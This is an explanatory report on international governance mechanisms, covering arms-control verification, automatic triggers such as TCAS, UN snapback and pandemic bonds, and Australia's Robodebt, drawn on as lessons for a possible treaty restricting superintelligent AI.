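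Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban the same day. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that the ban would be permanent and that a new cabinet-level department would police the industry. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a similar bill by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

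National laws like these could carry out a treaty but not replace one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

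## Arms control: instruments report and states judge

The draft treaty on superintelligence models its inspectors and much of its procedure on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Governments have used instruments to check compliance with those treaties for decades. Instruments and technical staff supply findings, but states have nearly always decided whether there has been a violation and what to do about it. The first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons would have given states much less say in those decisions.

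### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 states. In his speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and license and inspect the rest. It would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from harmless work.

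International ownership of enrichment plants would have made inspection much simpler. If governments may run these plants, an inspector has to work out what each one is for. Under Baruch's plan no government could run one, so possession alone would have been a clear violation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains.

Baruch took most of this from a report by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a public official, and added penalties. He wanted the treaty to fix them in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, so he asked them to give up the veto on this subject. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months. But he did not specify who would decide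 whether a violation had occurred.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. In November Stalin agreed to add special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

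Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the control system worked. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two bargaining cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep negotiating.

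The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Moscow could also see from the commission's vote roughly how it would fare in decisions without a veto.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that transparency conflicted with security, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. They think the veto probably mattered little anyway, because the only real sanction if control broke down was a threat of war.

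The Acheson-Lilienthal report also proposed supplying national power plants with "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not be used in weapons, but no such fuel is possible. Baruch was more cautious about denaturing, and wanted the authority to be able to redraw the line between dangerous and harmless activities as knowledge changed.

### From a missing kilogram to the Security Council

The IAEA has much less power than the authority Baruch proposed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries without nuclear weapons run their own reactors and enrichment plants if they accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards. Each country declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that inspectors must verify that a declaration is both correct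 and complete. Completeness is harder to check because inspectors have to look for material and facilities that the country hasn't declared.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships out 50. It should have 110 left, but inspectors measure 109. Someone may have stolen the missing kilogram, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be wrong. At a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a measurement error of one per cent would be 80 kilograms.

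The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by using a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so the error at the larger plant would be ten significant quantities, and weighing alone could not rule out a diversion. For uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 kilograms if its enrichment is below 20 per cent.

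The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* warns that a significant quantity is not the minimum amount needed for a bomb. It guides how thoroughly and how often inspectors check. A country that owns more than a significant quantity breaks no rule if it has declared the material and allows inspections.

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. At 60 per cent, that would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms, so the stock would amount to between ten and eleven of them, which is why *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

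Inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and after years of investigation Iran still had not explained them. This, rather than the size of the stock, put Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The agency's staff reported it to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted that Iran was in non-compliance, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

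Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a Board resolution from June, notes that the agency cannot confirm that Iran has kept all its declared nuclear material out of weapons, which is different from finding that Iran has diverted any. Inspectors have nothing to measure, and governments have to decide what the lack of evidence means. Iran's ambassador argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", while Western governments treated the refusal as a breach in its own right.

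The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, explains. But the Board decides when to do so. It voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. Russia and China voted against and, in a joint statement with Iran, complained that the referral risked politicising a technical matter.

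Both can veto any response in the Security Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls new action unlikely. After a similar referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. Those sanctions were suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal but had already returned in 2025 through a procedure that required no new Council decision.

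Although Iran could not stop the IAEA from reporting or the Board from voting, it could deny inspectors access, which left the agency with much less to report.

### Listening for a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies more heavily on instruments, because a large explosion can be detected from outside the country where it happens. The treaty is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it, and the United States, China, India and North Korea are among those that have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless operates the monitoring network, which is planned to include 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material.

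Software in Vienna combines the signals to estimate where and when each event happened. It produces a first automatic list within about two hours, then two revised lists over roughly half a day as more data arrive. Human analysts check the results, delete false events, correct locations and add events the software missed. They publish their conclusions in a reviewed bulletin.

Better software can reduce the analysts' work. In 2013 the computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that their statistical program, NET-VISA, missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software then in use. It also found some events that the analysts had overlooked. But even if the list of events were perfect, states would still decide whether one of them had tested a bomb.

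Another program screens out events that appear natural, such as earthquakes deeper than anyone could have drilled. An event that stays on the list is only unexplained, which is not enough to accuse anyone. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on the nature of any event to the member states. All of them are entitled to the data, so a country without its own seismic network can check the claims of one that has hundreds of sensors.

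North Korea's nuclear test of 12 February 2013 produced a seismic event of magnitude 4.9, which 94 seismic stations and two low-frequency sound stations detected. Governments received the first estimates in little more than an hour, before North Korea had announced the test. The seismic signals pointed to an explosion but could not prove that it was nuclear.

That evidence came 55 days later, when an air-sampling station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected two radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that nuclear fission produces. Their ratio was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier. The Security Council had already tightened its sanctions on 7 March, a month before the station detected the xenon. North Korea had said that it had tested a bomb, so there was no dispute for laboratory evidence to settle. The network would matter more if a country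 denied carrying out a test.

If the treaty were in force and a party was suspected of testing, any other party could request an inspection of the suspected party's territory. An Executive Council of 51 states would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 would have to vote in favour. Abstaining would therefore have the same effect as voting against, and 22 members could prevent an inspection by not attending.

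Inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days. The inspection then continues unless at least 26 members vote to end it. Drilling, which could bring up radioactive material from underground, needs separate approval from 26 members.

### An inspection that 31 votes can stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes inspections harder to block. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. To stop the inspection, at least three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, must vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

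If 25 members of each council want an inspection and all the others oppose it, the request fails under the test-ban treaty, which requires 30 votes in favor. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspection goes ahead because the 16 opponents are too few to block it.

| Decision | Votes needed | If the members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Report a state to the Security Council over nuclear safeguards | A majority of those voting on the 35-member Board | No report |
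| Impose UN sanctions | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | No sanctions |
| Begin a test-ban inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | No inspection |
| End a test-ban inspection after the progress report | 26 of 51 in favour of ending it | The inspection continues |
| Stop a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 31 of 41 in favour of stopping it | The inspection goes ahead |

A challenge inspection starts almost automatically, and a state that has joined the convention cannot lawfully refuse it. The state can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. The inspectors then report the facts, and member states, acting through the Executive Council, judge whether the state has broken the convention.

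The convention's rules make challenge inspections hard to stop, but no state requested one in the first 25 years. Even when governments accused Syria of using chemical weapons, they relied on special investigative missions instead. A government that requests an inspection may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and it may face a request in return.

The MIRI drafts for AI use the name "challenge inspection" but require the council to approve each inspection, whereas under the chemical weapons rule an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The chemical weapons rule would suit a treaty among rivals better, at least if they trusted one another not to abuse it.

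### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Many proposals for AI treaties start from nuclear arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and collected the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree about its dangers. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. It also finds no political will to create anything as elaborate as the IAEA.

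The objection about hiding is weaker for frontier models because training them currently requires large data centres. A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, included in Hatz's review, argues that states could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

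Thresholds are a bigger difficulty. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, so the IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. Someone would have to keep lowering a compute threshold because training methods keep improving, and states might have to accept each change before they had examined the evidence.

AI also has nothing like the test-ban network, which can detect an underground explosion from abroad without the consent of the government responsible. Satellite images may show a data centre or its cooling system, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Inspectors would need instruments on the site or access to its records to find that out, and a government could shut them out, as Iran has done.

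States may also be less willing to accept such intrusion over AI. Finke argues that they accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Hiroshima had shown what the weapon could do, and AI has had no comparable disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring a country much less strategic value once it can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A government might therefore accept a cap on warheads but refuse one on AI.

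Hatz defends the analogy despite these differences. Drafters can learn from the Baruch Plan's failure not to lock in one country's lead, and other ambitious plans are easier to propose because governments seriously discussed this one. These are good reasons to study the history, but much weaker reasons to copy the institutions.

Copying is a problem for AI safeguards. Inspectors can look for uranium missing from a plant, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place. Every chip in a data center could match the register while a copy of the model ran in another country.

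## Three international rules that act without a new decision

Under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, a finding usually has little effect until governments vote on it. Under a few other international rules, a defined event triggers a consequence without a new political decision. Airliners carry a system whose instructions pilots must follow even if a human controller contradicts them. In 2025 an existing UN resolution restored sanctions on Iran that Russia and China could normally have vetoed. In 2020 a World Bank scheme paid out for COVID-19 once case numbers satisfied a formula. All three rules were meant to prevent delay or deadlock, but their results were very different.

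### How aircraft coordinate a climb and a descent

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, explains how it works. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and every second it updates its estimate of when that aircraft will be closest. At cruising altitude, it warns the pilots of traffic up to 48 seconds before that moment. If the danger persists, it issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, up to 35 seconds before.

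If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange their choices by radio, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". They normally send the higher aircraft up and the lower one down, which keeps the flight paths from crossing. If both computers pick the same direction, the computer on the aircraft with the higher identification code reverses its choice. The pilots have five seconds to start the manoeuvre and should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute.

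TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off, and it cannot tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid one that does not report its altitude. It also does not receive the instructions controllers give to pilots. In 2002, controllers learned of a TCAS advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, a town in southern Germany. The responsible controller in Zurich was working alone at two desks. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

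| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller misses the message |
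| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

When the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, the captain replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The crew continued to descend, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either set of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS would have sent the aircraft in opposite directions. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

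TCAS could reverse its instructions only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would have made pilots trust it less. One condition was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so neither computer reversed its instruction. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from Europe's air traffic organisation, lists flaws in the reversal logic among the reasons for replacing the earlier version of the software.

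The rules for pilots were also contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had circulated training objectives in 1997 under which pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. But its operating procedures left pilots "full authority" to decide how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to controllers' instructions and also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, so the crew could not have complied with all of it.

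### Giving the machine priority

Two airliners had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001 after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and a crew manoeuvred against its advisory. Japanese investigators recommended stronger rules in a report dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen. In August, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) asked states to make sure their pilots put the advisory first. (ACAS is ICAO's name for this kind of system.) ICAO then consulted states about amending its procedures. Most states that responded supported the change, and the Council approved it in 2003, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003).

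Under ICAO's amended *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, a pilot must follow an advisory immediately, even if a controller has given a conflicting instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. ICAO's reason is that controllers may not know about the advisory. This is a modest argument for giving a machine priority, because it requires only that the machine have information the controller lacks, not that it have better judgement.

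A pilot need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or the ground take precedence. ICAO also kept the sentence about "full authority" almost unchanged. In its report the following year, the BFU criticised the earlier version for giving pilots a freedom it thought was incompatible with the system. Governments formally left the final decision with the pilot, even though the case for obeying a machine is unusually strong here.

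States can also depart from the rule. It belongs to ICAO's procedures, which rank below its Standards. According to ICAO, states do not have to notify it under Article 38 when they depart from procedures, although they must publish significant differences. Before the accident, Russia had published a different right-of-way rule for aircraft converging at the same level. A pilot was to descend if the other aircraft was on the left and climb if it was on the right. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the Russian rule would have required the Tupolev to descend, though the BFU did not name the rule as a cause of the accident.

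Many governments have instead made ICAO's text binding. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a British regulation inherited from EU law, repeats the text almost word for word. The regulation adds that after a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. A European Union (2025) regulation requires the newer software or its successor on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. In 2002 Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, but its airlines had to install it to fly to Europe.

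Pilots have complied less reliably than states. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories from a year of radar records in busy European airspace. Many crews did not follow them correctly, and for the types of advisory with the lowest compliance, only about a third did. Aircraft tended to pass closer together when crews failed to comply. The study did not examine why crews failed to comply. Pilots may sometimes see the other aircraft and think the advice unnecessary, or they may react too slowly. ICAO expects the successor system, ACAS X, to give fewer unnecessary alerts, which could improve compliance if distrust is part of the problem.

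Most of these failures are less dangerous than the one at Überlingen. In 912 of the 1,084 encounters in the European data, only one aircraft received an advisory, so no second crew was following the opposite instruction. According to ICAO's training material, when two systems coordinate, a crew that ignores its advisory leaves the other aircraft with less protection than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS.

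### Turning the veto round

In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its promises, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new ones. The negotiators' solution, known as snapback, became part of Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

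The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference work, sets out the relevant paragraphs and calls the mechanism "novel". It has three steps:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
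3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again.

Snapback leaves every veto in place but reverses its effect. If 14 of the Council's 15 members want Iran to keep its sanctions relief and France does not, France can veto the resolution that continues the relief, and the sanctions return. Under the usual procedure, Russia could veto new sanctions even if the other 14 members wanted to impose them.

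A state's belief that Iran's failures were significant was enough to start the process. The resolution did not require the Security Council to determine this, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reported that it had. The International Atomic Energy Agency's findings could support a complaint, but the mechanism did not depend on them. It did not take into account the quality of the evidence, the complaining state's own conduct or the prospects for diplomacy. All the old sanctions returned together, with no milder option.

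### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom told the Council on 12 August 2025 that the conditions for snapback had been met (United Nations, 2025). On 28 August they formally notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. They had a strong factual case, because the deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. They also had little time left, because Resolution 2231 and the snapback mechanism were both due to expire on 18 October.

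The three governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They and Iran did not reach an agreement. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. The resolution needed nine votes and got four, so it failed without a veto.

Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. Their draft welcomed a new agreement between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency and urged all sides to return to negotiations, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The draft failed on 26 September, again with four votes in favour. The sanctions returned the following evening, 30 days after the notification.

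Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had no right to start snapback because they had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their promises to Iran. The Europeans replied that they had activated the dispute procedure in January 2020. The resolution did not name a court or other body to settle this disagreement. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that Resolution 2231 had expired, as it would have without snapback.

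The EU restored its own sanctions within two days of the UN measures. But the UN measures include restrictions on selling major weapons to Iran, and the most likely sellers are Russia and China. The automatic procedure could change the legal position without either country's consent but could not make Russian or Chinese officials stop a shipment.

An earlier attempt to start snapback, by the United States in August 2020, had gone even worse. The United States had left the deal two years before, but it argued that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Most of the Council, including Britain and France, disagreed, and the Council's presidents took no action on the American notification. The United States still announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government applied them. In both years, the outcome depended on whether other states accepted that the country sending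 the notification had the right to do so.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries faster. For the insurance part of the scheme, the Bank sold $320 million of bonds in 2017. Buyers received interest but would lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met certain conditions. The Bank arranged another $105 million of cover through contracts called swaps.

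The Bank chose the conditions in consultation with the World Health Organization, using data from past outbreaks. AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company, calculated whether an outbreak met them. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists those for a coronavirus:

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total cases | At least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries eligible for World Bank lending |
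| Time since the outbreak began | At least 12 weeks |
| Confirmed cases | More than 20 per cent of the total |
| Spread | More than one country, each with at least 20 deaths |
| Growth | An exponential rise in cases in countries eligible for World Bank lending |

Ebola had its own thresholds, including at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people there but only a handful in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing towards the response. Health workers' success in containing the virus had helped to keep deaths in Uganda below the threshold.

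The facility also had a separate cash fund that a committee could spend at its discretion, including on emergencies that did not fit the formula. The fund gave $61.4 million for this outbreak and a smaller one in Congo earlier in 2018, and its money arrived within days of a decision.

### Waiting for COVID-19 to qualify

Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* dates the start of the COVID-19 outbreak to 31 December 2019. Counting from that date, the 12-week condition alone ruled out a payout before 24 March 2020, almost two weeks after the World Health Organization began calling the outbreak a pandemic. An early calculation found that the outbreak still did not qualify. In the Gulf Times, the researcher Felix Stein complained that even the largest possible payout would have been "too expensive, too slow and too small".

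The growth condition was first met in the week beginning 31 March. AIR needed the following week's data to confirm this, so its report was not ready until 16 April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided the money among 64 countries, and they had received all of it by the end of September.

The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. Artemis, a news service on catastrophe bonds, reports that it came from investors in the safer part of the scheme, who lost 16.67 per cent of their $275 million, and those in the riskier part, who lost all of their $150 million. The average country received about $3 million. The payout exceeded the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums, but only because a pandemic occurred before the cover ended in July 2020.

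The formula relied on reported cases. Many poor countries could not get enough tests to prove they had an outbreak, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*. When the conditions were met, the world's poorest countries accounted for only 0.62 per cent of reported cases. Some of them may have had few infections at that stage, but a country with hardly any laboratories would have reported few cases however many infections it had.

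Nobody resisted the payout, and the bondholders could not have withheld the money because they had handed it over in 2017. One investor, Dirk Schmelzer, told ProgramBusiness that the transaction had worked well from an investor's perspective but had not provided fast funding. The poorest countries had two seats on the steering body but no vote. Three donors, Australia, Germany and Japan, held the votes. The World Bank did not renew the insurance and closed the whole facility in 2021.

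### When automatic rules hold

Collision avoidance suggests that governments accept automatic rules when the task is narrow, time is short and everyone wants the same result. The three cases together partly support this explanation.

| | Task | Time | Interests when the rule operated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Separate two aircraft vertically | Up to 35 seconds | Shared | States adopted it; pilots often follow it imperfectly |
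| Snapback | Respond to a claimed breach of a long agreement | 30 days | Opposed | Some states applied the sanctions; Russia and China refused |
| Pandemic bonds | Check cases, deaths and growth | Months | Opposed: investors lost what poor countries gained | Investors paid in full, but late |

Shared interests matter most in the aviation case. Neither crew gains anything by ignoring the system, and a government that told its pilots to ignore it would endanger its own citizens. But the aircraft at Überlingen collided even though both crews wanted to avoid a collision. The crews disagreed only about whom to obey, so they also needed a clear rule about whose instructions took priority.

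States' interests aligned when they wrote the snapback rule but had diverged by the time they used it. Russia and China voted for the mechanism in 2015, when it helped to secure a deal they wanted. Ten years later, they were much closer to Iran and on far worse terms with Europe. A state's consent to an automatic rule is therefore weak evidence that it will respect the result many years later.

Lack of time justifies giving TCAS priority, since 35 seconds is too short for people to confer. Snapback's purpose was to overcome a veto, not to save time. The Security Council can act by an ordinary vote in less than 30 days when its permanent members agree, as it did when it tightened sanctions on North Korea 23 days after the nuclear test of February 2013. Overcoming a veto also gave the losing side a reason to reject snapback.

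The pandemic bonds are the main exception to this explanation. Interests conflicted and the process took months, but the payout went through because the investors had already paid. The narrow formula also made the rule easier to carry out, because it left little to argue about. It did not make the result any better, since it was narrow partly because it omitted things that mattered, such as untested patients and a severe epidemic largely confined to one country.

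The explanation leaves out who has to act after the trigger. TCAS relies on pilots who want to survive, and the bonds relied on money the World Bank already held. Snapback relied on customs officers, banks and ministries in countries whose governments opposed it. An AI treaty might require chip exports to stop after a sensor reading unless a council voted to continue them. It would have the same weakness as snapback, because each exporting country would still have to stop its own companies. States could reduce this problem by depositing money in advance with a neutral body and forfeiting it if they violated the treaty. They would still have to trust whoever certified the violation, and a rich government might think a breakthrough in AI was worth losing the deposit.

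Frequent use also makes an automatic rule easier to improve. One year of European radar data contained more than 1,000 encounters with TCAS advisories. Engineers and regulators have revised both the software and the instructions for pilots since Überlingen. Snapback has restored sanctions only once, and the pandemic insurance paid out only once. A trigger that responds to forbidden AI training might also operate very rarely. Unless states tested it in exercises, they might discover its faults only during a real crisis.

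## Automated public decisions inside states

Governments have automated far more decisions about their own residents than about one another, and courts and public inquiries have examined some of the failures closely. A welfare claimant who rejects an automated finding is in a weaker position than a state, because the government that runs the system also pays her benefit and can deduct the supposed debt from it. Russia and China, by contrast, could reject the UN sanctions that returned automatically in 2025 and decline to apply them.

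### How averaging created a debt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government ran an automated system, commonly called Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data gave only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

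Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses the job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the second half. In this invented example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
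| Benefit received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Earnings assumed after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | No claim to check | A$125 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$425 |

Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. On that income her benefit would be 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a supposed debt of 13 × 425 = A$5,525. A 10 per cent penalty, which the real scheme could add, would bring it to about A$6,078.

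The same formula would have given the correct result for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It gives the wrong result for the student because the benefit falls to zero at A$1,250, so the last A$750 of her pay in each fortnight she worked did not affect her entitlement. Averaging moved half her pay into fortnights when she earned nothing, where most of it reduced her calculated entitlement.

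The student's case was typical. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed government data for the later public inquiry and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter. He explained in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

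### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, an officer who noticed a mismatch examined the file and could ask the employer for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme considered this plainly unreasonable because nobody had told recipients to keep the evidence (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

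If a recipient did not reply, the system averaged the income and raised a debt. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department automatically withheld part of their payments. The department could also take former recipients' tax refunds, mostly through notices that no official had written. This was the degree of delegation described earlier in which a finding triggers a consequence unless someone stops it. The burden of stopping it fell on people who might not have their old payslips, rather than on governments with diplomats and lawyers, as it did under snapback.

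Officials had many warnings. A pilot indicated that, at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff complained, and by early 2017 the press and welfare groups did too. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the scheme continued. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, one department concealed legal advice from 2014 and another avoided inconvenient questions.

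The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and suggested that incompetence was a likelier explanation than conspiracy. Two years later the Royal Commission, which had more evidence, reported "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them.

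A scheme that ministers wanted for its savings cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026). The total includes a further settlement of A$548.5 million, which a judge approved in June 2026.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them, and a body with power to audit such systems. Publication alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because the method was simple arithmetic and critics had understood it for almost three years before the government abandoned it. Robodebt would probably also fall outside the Council of Europe convention because it was a formula written by officials.

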